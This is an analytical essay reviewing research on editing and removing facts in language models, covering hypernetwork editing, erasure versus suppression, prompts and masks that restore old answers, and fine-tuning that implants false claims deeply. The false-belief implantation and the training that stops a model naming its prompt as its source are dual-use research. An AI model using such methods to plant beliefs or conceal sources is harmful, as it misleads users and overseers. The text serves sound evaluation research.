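Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found in *PropMEND* that 31.9% of the answers in their test set appeared word for word in the edited fact, so a model could get them right by copying. They scored those questions separately and tested every method on the same questions, whether or not its edit had worked.

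Their own method trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to improve edits. It takes the gradient that ordinary training on a new fact would produce and changes it before the model's weights move. An older method, MEND, trains its hypernetwork so that the edited model can answer paraphrases of the fact. PropMEND trains on $P$ questions $q_i$ whose answers $a_i$ follow from it:

$$L = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\tilde{W}}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

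$\tilde{W}$ stands for the weights after the edit. A further term penalises changes to unrelated answers. The scores are for a Llama model with a billion weights. The last column covers answers that should stay the same and don't appear in the edit.

| Method | Should change, answer in the edit | Should change, answer not in the edit | Should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
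| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary training on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

Ordinary training scored very well when the model could copy the answer and worse than no edit when it couldn't. PropMEND scored the same as putting the fact in the prompt. But it also beat the unedited model on questions whose answers should have stayed the same, so its hypernetwork had probably learned both how to extend an edit to related questions and something about this kind of question.

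Many RippleEdits questions concern obscure people, whose siblings or employers the model may never have known. The PropMEND team therefore wrote stories that link an invented person or company to well-known things. One story says that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and the model has to name the currency of his birth country. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, PropMEND answered 64.0% of such questions correctly when its hypernetwork had trained on the same entities and relations. The score fell to about 34% when either the entities or the relations were new, and to 17.7% when both were. Putting the story in the prompt gave 51.9% in that last case.

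Making the hypernetwork about 20 times as large and training it on 30,000 stories instead of 4,000 didn't close the gap. The score on familiar entities and relations rose to 98.5%, but the score when both were new was 17.8%. PropMEND can evidently learn to propagate an edit through entities and relations it was trained on, but it has not learned a general rule for drawing consequences. The stories also add facts about invented subjects, so the edits don't have to remove an old belief.

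*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers larger models, 13 in all, with 1 to 123 billion weights. The researchers arranged knowledge about biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies, with broad concepts at the root and specific details at the leaves. A change should spread downwards if made at the root but stay local if made at a leaf. They edited at each level with AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn, using between 1 and 10,000 examples, then tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions. In this study ReLearn also taught the models a new fact, so both methods replaced knowledge.

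Luo and colleagues conclude that editing spreads too far and unlearning doesn't spread far enough, but their measure doesn't support the claim about editing. They count an edit as spreading too far when the model then gets questions about related facts wrong. Those questions test whether the edit has correctly updated the related facts, so an edit that changed only the target fact would also be counted as spreading too far.

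They also report that root edits have a lower ceiling than leaf edits. With MEND, leaf edits scored higher than root edits in 19 of 20 comparisons. But after 1,000 examples with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 70B averaged about 39% for root edits and 33% for leaf edits across the four subjects, where guessing would score 25%. Each subject's score appears to be based on only 24 questions. The levels are also hard to interpret. One root question is when scientists discovered the double helix, and one leaf question is how the discovery affected forensic science. Moving the discovery from 1953 to 1955 gives little reason to change the second answer.

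So the evidence that edits fail to reach their consequences is good for small models and older methods, and thin for large ones.

### Every warranted change, or as few as possible?

Under a Bayesian standard, a reasoner makes every change that the new information warrants, while under minimal change, the reasoner gives up as little as possible. Under both, beliefs about unrelated facts stay the same. For example, evidence about Arthur's school doesn't affect the probability that the Space Needle is in Seattle. A reasoner who accepts a new claim also can't keep beliefs that contradict it under either standard.

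In one sense, a Bayesian update *is* a minimal change. Let $P$ be the old probabilities and $E$ the new information. For any new distribution $Q$ that treats $E$ as certain,

$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = -\log P(E) + D_{KL}\big(Q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid E)\big)$$

The first part is the same for every such $Q$, and the second is zero only when $Q$ is the Bayesian answer, $P(\cdot \mid E)$, so no other way of accepting $E$ stays closer to the old probabilities. Conditioning on $E$ can still change many beliefs, because the formula measures divergence between distributions, not the number of beliefs that change.

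The two standards give different answers when facts support but don't strictly imply each other. A reasoner who wants to give up as few beliefs as possible can change its belief about Arthur's school and still believe he is an architect, since nothing contradicts that. But if the school is good evidence about his occupation, a Bayesian has to lower the probability that he is an architect.

Minimal removal and Bayesian updating also treat supporting facts differently. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Xavier being Wyatt's father and 0.6 to Xavier being Camila's husband, with the two independent and Camila being Wyatt's mother exactly when both are true. Camila then turns out not to be his mother. Both methods treat the marriage as the more likely mistake. Minimal removal can delete the marriage and leave the probability that Xavier is the father unchanged, whereas Bayesian updating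 lowers the probability of the marriage to 0.13 and that of Xavier being the father to 0.78. An engineer who follows the Bayesian standard would therefore have to weaken associations as well as remove them, and the removal methods described earlier aren't designed to produce a chosen level of confidence.

Bayesian reasoning doesn't easily cover giving up a belief without learning anything new, because a Bayesian changes their mind only in response to evidence. There are at least two ways to adapt the standard, and they give different results. Before the edit, the documents mostly placed Arthur at the first school. If the reasoner learns that he *didn't* go there, the other two schools share all the probability, and the chance that he is an architect falls to about 0.17. If the reasoner only discards the seven sentences that placed him there, the first school keeps a probability of 0.25, and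 the chance that he is an architect is 0.30. An engineer should aim for the first result when removing a false claim and the second when removing an unproven one.

Applying a Bayesian standard also requires estimating how strongly one fact supports another, which is hard outside an artificial world. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered species. If it turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but even experts might disagree about how much. Working out every consequence would also take time and computing power that a system could use for other tasks. When nobody can estimate how much another fact depends on the edited one, leaving it alone is a sensible default, which also follows from the principle of minimal change.

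The standards can conflict when a claim is private. Suppose Camila is Wyatt's mother and the family wants a model to forget it. A Bayesian who still has good evidence about who Wyatt's father is and whom he married would rightly infer that Camila is the mother. Deep removal deletes at least one of those supporting facts, which a Bayesian standard would count as an error.

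## Does an edited model lose the claim or only stop saying it?

A model that no longer places the Space Needle in Seattle may have lost the association, or it may retain the association while a stronger signal keeps it from reaching the output. Researchers call the first case erasure and the second suppression. An ordinary test can't distinguish the two, because "Seattle" becomes unlikely either way.

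What could tell them apart is a change to the edited model that carries no information about the tower. If "Seattle" comes back after such a change, it must have come from the weights. Many tests don't meet this condition. A prompt that mentions Seattle gives the model an answer to copy, and training on the old fact can simply teach it again. (Guo and colleagues avoided the second problem by retraining on half of their athletes and testing the other half.)

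If the old answer returns during a test of this kind, the edit didn't erase it. But even a good test can't show that the edit did erase it, because some other change might still bring the answer back.

A ROME edit must work partly by suppressing the old answer, because it leaves the other layers' contributions towards "Seattle" in place. Researchers still need to measure how much of the old answer survives and whether different edits suppress it in different ways.

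### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that many edits rely on. They edited CounterFact facts in three models with ROME and MEMIT. They then trained a single mask that switches off a small part of an edited matrix so that the old objects become more likely than the new ones, and tested it on edits not used to train it. Since the mask is the same for every fact, it can't contain a separate correction for each one.

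| Method and model | Weights switched off in one edited matrix | Old object ahead of the new one | Top answer same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

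Without the mask, the old object was ahead in at most 7.2% of cases.

A bias towards common true answers, such as "French" for somebody's native language, can't easily explain how the ROME mask performs on new relations. The mask might have learned such a bias, because the 3,000 ROME edits used for training had only 236 different old objects and the test edits involved the same ten relations. But when the team tried the mask on ten other relations, it still put the old object ahead in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA.

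Holmov and colleagues think these edits work by drawing excessive attention to the edited subject. The edited layer writes a very strong signal at the end of the subject's name, and later attention layers carry so much of it to the end of the prompt that the new answer outscores the old one. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score about 35-fold. Later attention layers also contributed far more than before, while later MLPs contributed about as much as they had to the old answer. The mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention.

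These measurements don't quite establish *excessive attention*, because what an attention layer adds to an answer depends on both the weight it gives the subject and the contents of the subject's vector. A layer could give the Space Needle the same weight as before and still contribute more towards the answer "Paris", because the subject's vector now points more strongly towards Paris. Earlier work that the team cites did find unusually high attention scores for edited subjects, so both effects may contribute.

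When the researchers kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, success fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME needs the masked weights, which is probably true of ROME as it stands. But its formula assumes that the whole matrix is in use, so switching off part of it would spoil some edits anyway. Useful comparisons would include a random mask of the same size and a version of ROME that accounts for the mask.

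The unedited models also assigned low probabilities to many of the old objects, averaging 0.045 in GPT-2 XL and 0.000025 in LLaMA. In LLaMA, the comparison may therefore often have been between two answers that the model would never have given. The last column of the table is better evidence than the one before it because it shows the model returning to its own former answer. It supports the view that most ROME and MEMIT edits suppress the old claim rather than remove it. The team did not test AlphaEdit, hypernetworks or removal by training.

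### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Users can also bring back an old answer without changing the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the prompt. They used three kinds of text: a Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object's name repeated several times, and a question that states the old fact. For example, if an edit replaces Joe Biden with Donald Trump as US president, the question is "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

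One study tested seven editing methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models. After editing with AlphaEdit, LLaMA3 gave the new answer on every plain CounterFact prompt. But it went back to the old answer on 72.5% of prompts that included a summary, 68.2% of those with a repeated name and 34.5% of those with a question. With MEMIT, the figures were 52.8%, 40.2% and 37.2%.

These rates are weak evidence of how often edits fail in general, because the team built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to its old answer. They do show that some edits with perfect scores break easily, and that AlphaEdit is vulnerable to prompts the team selected by testing other editing methods.

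The three kinds of text may not show that the old association survived, because they all contain the old answer and the model might be copying it. Repeating a third name would test this. If "Denver, Denver, Denver" makes the model put the Space Needle in Denver, then its return to "Seattle" after "Seattle, Seattle, Seattle" doesn't show that the old association is still in its weights.

Xie and colleagues traced the old answer to particular attention heads in the later layers. Switching off these heads in LLaMA3 after ROME edits lowered the probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6%. But switching off heads that copy a name from earlier in the prompt would have the same effect. At the end of the subject's name, in the early layers, the old answer always ranked below the new one, so the edit was still working there and the old answer came in later.

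Later attention carries the new answer in Holmov and colleagues' tests and the old answer here. These results conflict less than they seem to, because attention may pass on whichever answer is strongest in the prompt and in the subject's vector.

Xie and colleagues also tested removal, using gradient ascent to remove knowledge about 50 targets from a Llama model with 3 billion weights, one target at a time. They then kept only the 50 questions, covering 26 targets, that the model refused to answer on their own but answered correctly when the researchers added specially optimised text. Again, a few late attention heads contributed to the recovered answers. This suggests that a reply such as "I don't have information about that" doesn't prove removal. But optimised text can also push a model towards things it never learned, so we would need to know how much harder it is to get a wrong answer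 out of the same model.

### "Is", "is not" and "true"

A model that has really adopted a new claim should also handle its denial. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. One edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then gave the model "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the model had learned the new fact, it should continue with anything except "English". They also asked it whether the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. These are the results for AlphaEdit on Llama-3:

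| Dataset | New object on the edited prompt | New object after "not" | Calls the new claim true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 65.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 33.5% |

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but the third row doesn't support that. They also don't report what the unedited models output after "not". If those models often continued with "French", the problem with negation would have existed before the edit.

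Editing has been compared to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny and meaningless change to a picture makes a classifier call a panda a gibbon. There may be a simpler explanation for why an edited model can answer "English" even after "is not". Methods in the ROME family act at the end of the subject's name, which comes before "is" or "is not", so the edited layer's output there can't depend on which one follows. The layer pushes towards "English" in both cases, and only the unedited layers after it can respond to the "not".

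The same feature makes it risky to remove a claim by editing in its denial. When Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to insert denials such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" into Llama-3, the model gave the denied object on 83.0% of the positive CounterFact prompts. Editing in "The Space Needle is not in Seattle" would probably strengthen the link to Seattle.

After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen wrote the new object on 86.0% of the edited CounterFact prompts but called the new claim true only 31.2% of the time. It may have used the old association when judging the new claim, or it may have been too damaged to answer sensibly, as Anand's exam results for the same model and method suggest. Asking whether the *old* claim is true would help to separate these explanations, and it is the most important question when the goal is to remove a claim.

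### How deep does an implanted claim go?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose a broader test of whether a model treats a claim as knowledge. What they call belief depth has three parts:

- **Generality:** does the model use the claim in related tasks? After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it has to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
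- **Robustness:** does the claim hold up when a prompt tells the model that its training included something false, or when a second model argues against it over four turns?
- **Internal representation:** do probes that separate true from false statements put the claim among the true ones?

The team implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a larger model than most editing studies use. The claims ranged from plausible news to a new law of gravity. They compared three methods. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written to be convincing. The second was AlphaEdit, with each claim broken into single-sentence edits. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, in which the claim was true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

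Prompting worked well in related tasks, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three parts, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest, though the claims were much more complicated than the triples it was designed for. Training on documents did best. The model used those claims when reasoning about distant consequences and mostly kept them in the debates, except when they contradicted basic science.

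Longer reasoning made little difference to claims implanted through documents. The team gave Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and prompted it to look for contradictions, but the model rarely changed an answer it had reached early in its reasoning. They tested only claims implanted through documents, so the result doesn't show whether a ROME or AlphaEdit edit would survive longer reasoning.

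All of this concerns adding claims, which is a different task from withdrawing one. With small changes, the same tests could check whether the old claim still appears in related tasks and survives a challenge. For example, if the model still set a smart oven to 350°F, that would show that the old claim continues to guide it, even if the model never states the temperature.

The training method's success carries over less well to removing claims. Implanting a new claim deeply didn't necessarily erase the old one. In one transcript, Qwen gave 350°F as the common advice but chose 450°F. Another model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. After this training, the probes classified the original claims as false, but that doesn't show the claims were removed, because a model must still represent a claim to represent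 it as false.

The method also needs a detailed story to replace the old one. For Arve Hjalmar Holmen, an honest story would be that he is a private person with no convictions. Training on thousands of documents about him might make the model mention him more often. Slocum and colleagues' models mentioned the implanted claims too readily in unrelated answers when trained without the ordinary web pages and a marker at the start of each invented document.

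A newer experiment separates depth from erasure even more clearly. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to treat any claim in a marked slot of its system prompt as its own knowledge. They counted how often it acted on a claim without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about claims it had never trained on, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 other claims. The claims held up less well under challenge than those implanted by training a model on each one.

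They also used the Jacobian lens to count how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal vectors. In the original model, these words appeared more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained a true one, but not in the trained model.

But Sutradhar and Roger had also trained this model to answer as before when the slot was empty, so the old associations are presumably still in its weights, and emptying the slot should bring the old answers back. A model can act on a new claim and show no internal sign of doubt by this measure while the old claim is still available to it.

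Their last training stage rewarded the model for not naming the prompt as its source, and their main score partly measures the same behavior. They warn that this makes the score harder to trust. The same problem would arise if an engineer used the same questions to train a removal and to check it.

### Why scores look better than the edits

An edited model can have all these problems and still get a nearly perfect score on the usual tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on ordinary quiz questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. The edited model answered 38.5% of them correctly on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

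To find the source of the difference, they changed the test for Llama-3-8B in several ways, using 3,000 questions. Each row in this table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Add instructions to the prompt | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Let the model write its own tokens | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Have another model judge the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
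| Let the answer run to a natural stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The first change matters because the usual test reuses the exact prompt from the edit. Real users add instructions and context, and even a short instruction lowered the scores.

The second change ends teacher forcing, the practice of giving the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it predicts each next one. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that under teacher forcing, the model's own earlier tokens don't affect its later ones, so one mistake can't lead to another. Because this overstates how well a model would answer on its own, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free writing as one of its core measures.

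For removal, the same practice can have the opposite effect. Suppose the old answer has three tokens and a removal has cut the probability of the first to 0.01. Given that first token, the model may still assign the other two probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99. By a score that counts matching tokens, two thirds of the answer remains, although the model would write the whole answer less than 1% of the time.

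The largest drop in the table came from letting the model finish its output. The usual test cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, so it misses whatever follows. Edited models often repeated themselves, drifted off the subject or contradicted the answer they had just given. This gap in the test is serious when the goal is to withdraw a claim, because a model could say "Paris" and describe the view over Seattle in the next sentence.

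The order of the changes affects how much each seems to matter, so the table doesn't show a fixed effect for each one. Yang and colleagues also left out questions that require reasoning from the edited fact, so their stricter test can still miss a model that gives the new answer when asked directly but relies on the old one in a longer argument.

### When silence is enough

Suppression is often enough. The Hamburg injunction forbids xAI from asserting or spreading a claim about Campact, so compliance depends on what Grok publishes. An invented software package does no harm until an assistant recommends it. A company that runs the model itself can monitor the outputs, add a filter and intervene when the claim comes back.

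Erasing a claim can be the wrong goal. If a user asks whether Holmen killed his sons, the best answer is that the story is false, and a model that retains nothing of the story may be less able to say so. Suppression is also easier to undo if the correction turns out to be wrong.

But the edit has to keep the model from asserting the claim in ordinary use. People who have heard a false accusation will ask about it by name, with questions much like those that Xie and colleagues put before their prompts. Whether the model then copies the accusation from the question or retrieves it from its weights makes no difference to the person accused.

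Some purposes need more than silence:

- **Published weights.** Anyone who downloads a model can change it, and Holmov and colleagues' results suggest that most ROME and MEMIT edits are reversible. Later fine-tuning might also weaken an edit by accident.
- **Secrets.** Someone who wants a private or dangerous fact will try many prompts, so a refusal to the obvious one offers little protection. Even erasing the fact isn't enough if other facts in the model imply it.
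- **Decisions.** A model that screens job applicants could rank a man lower because of a false conviction that it never mentions. Tests of what the model says would miss this, so an engineer would have to compare its decisions about him with its decisions about similar people.
- **Objections to storage.** noyb's objection to blocking outputs applies to a suppressed association too, however rarely the model repeats the claim.
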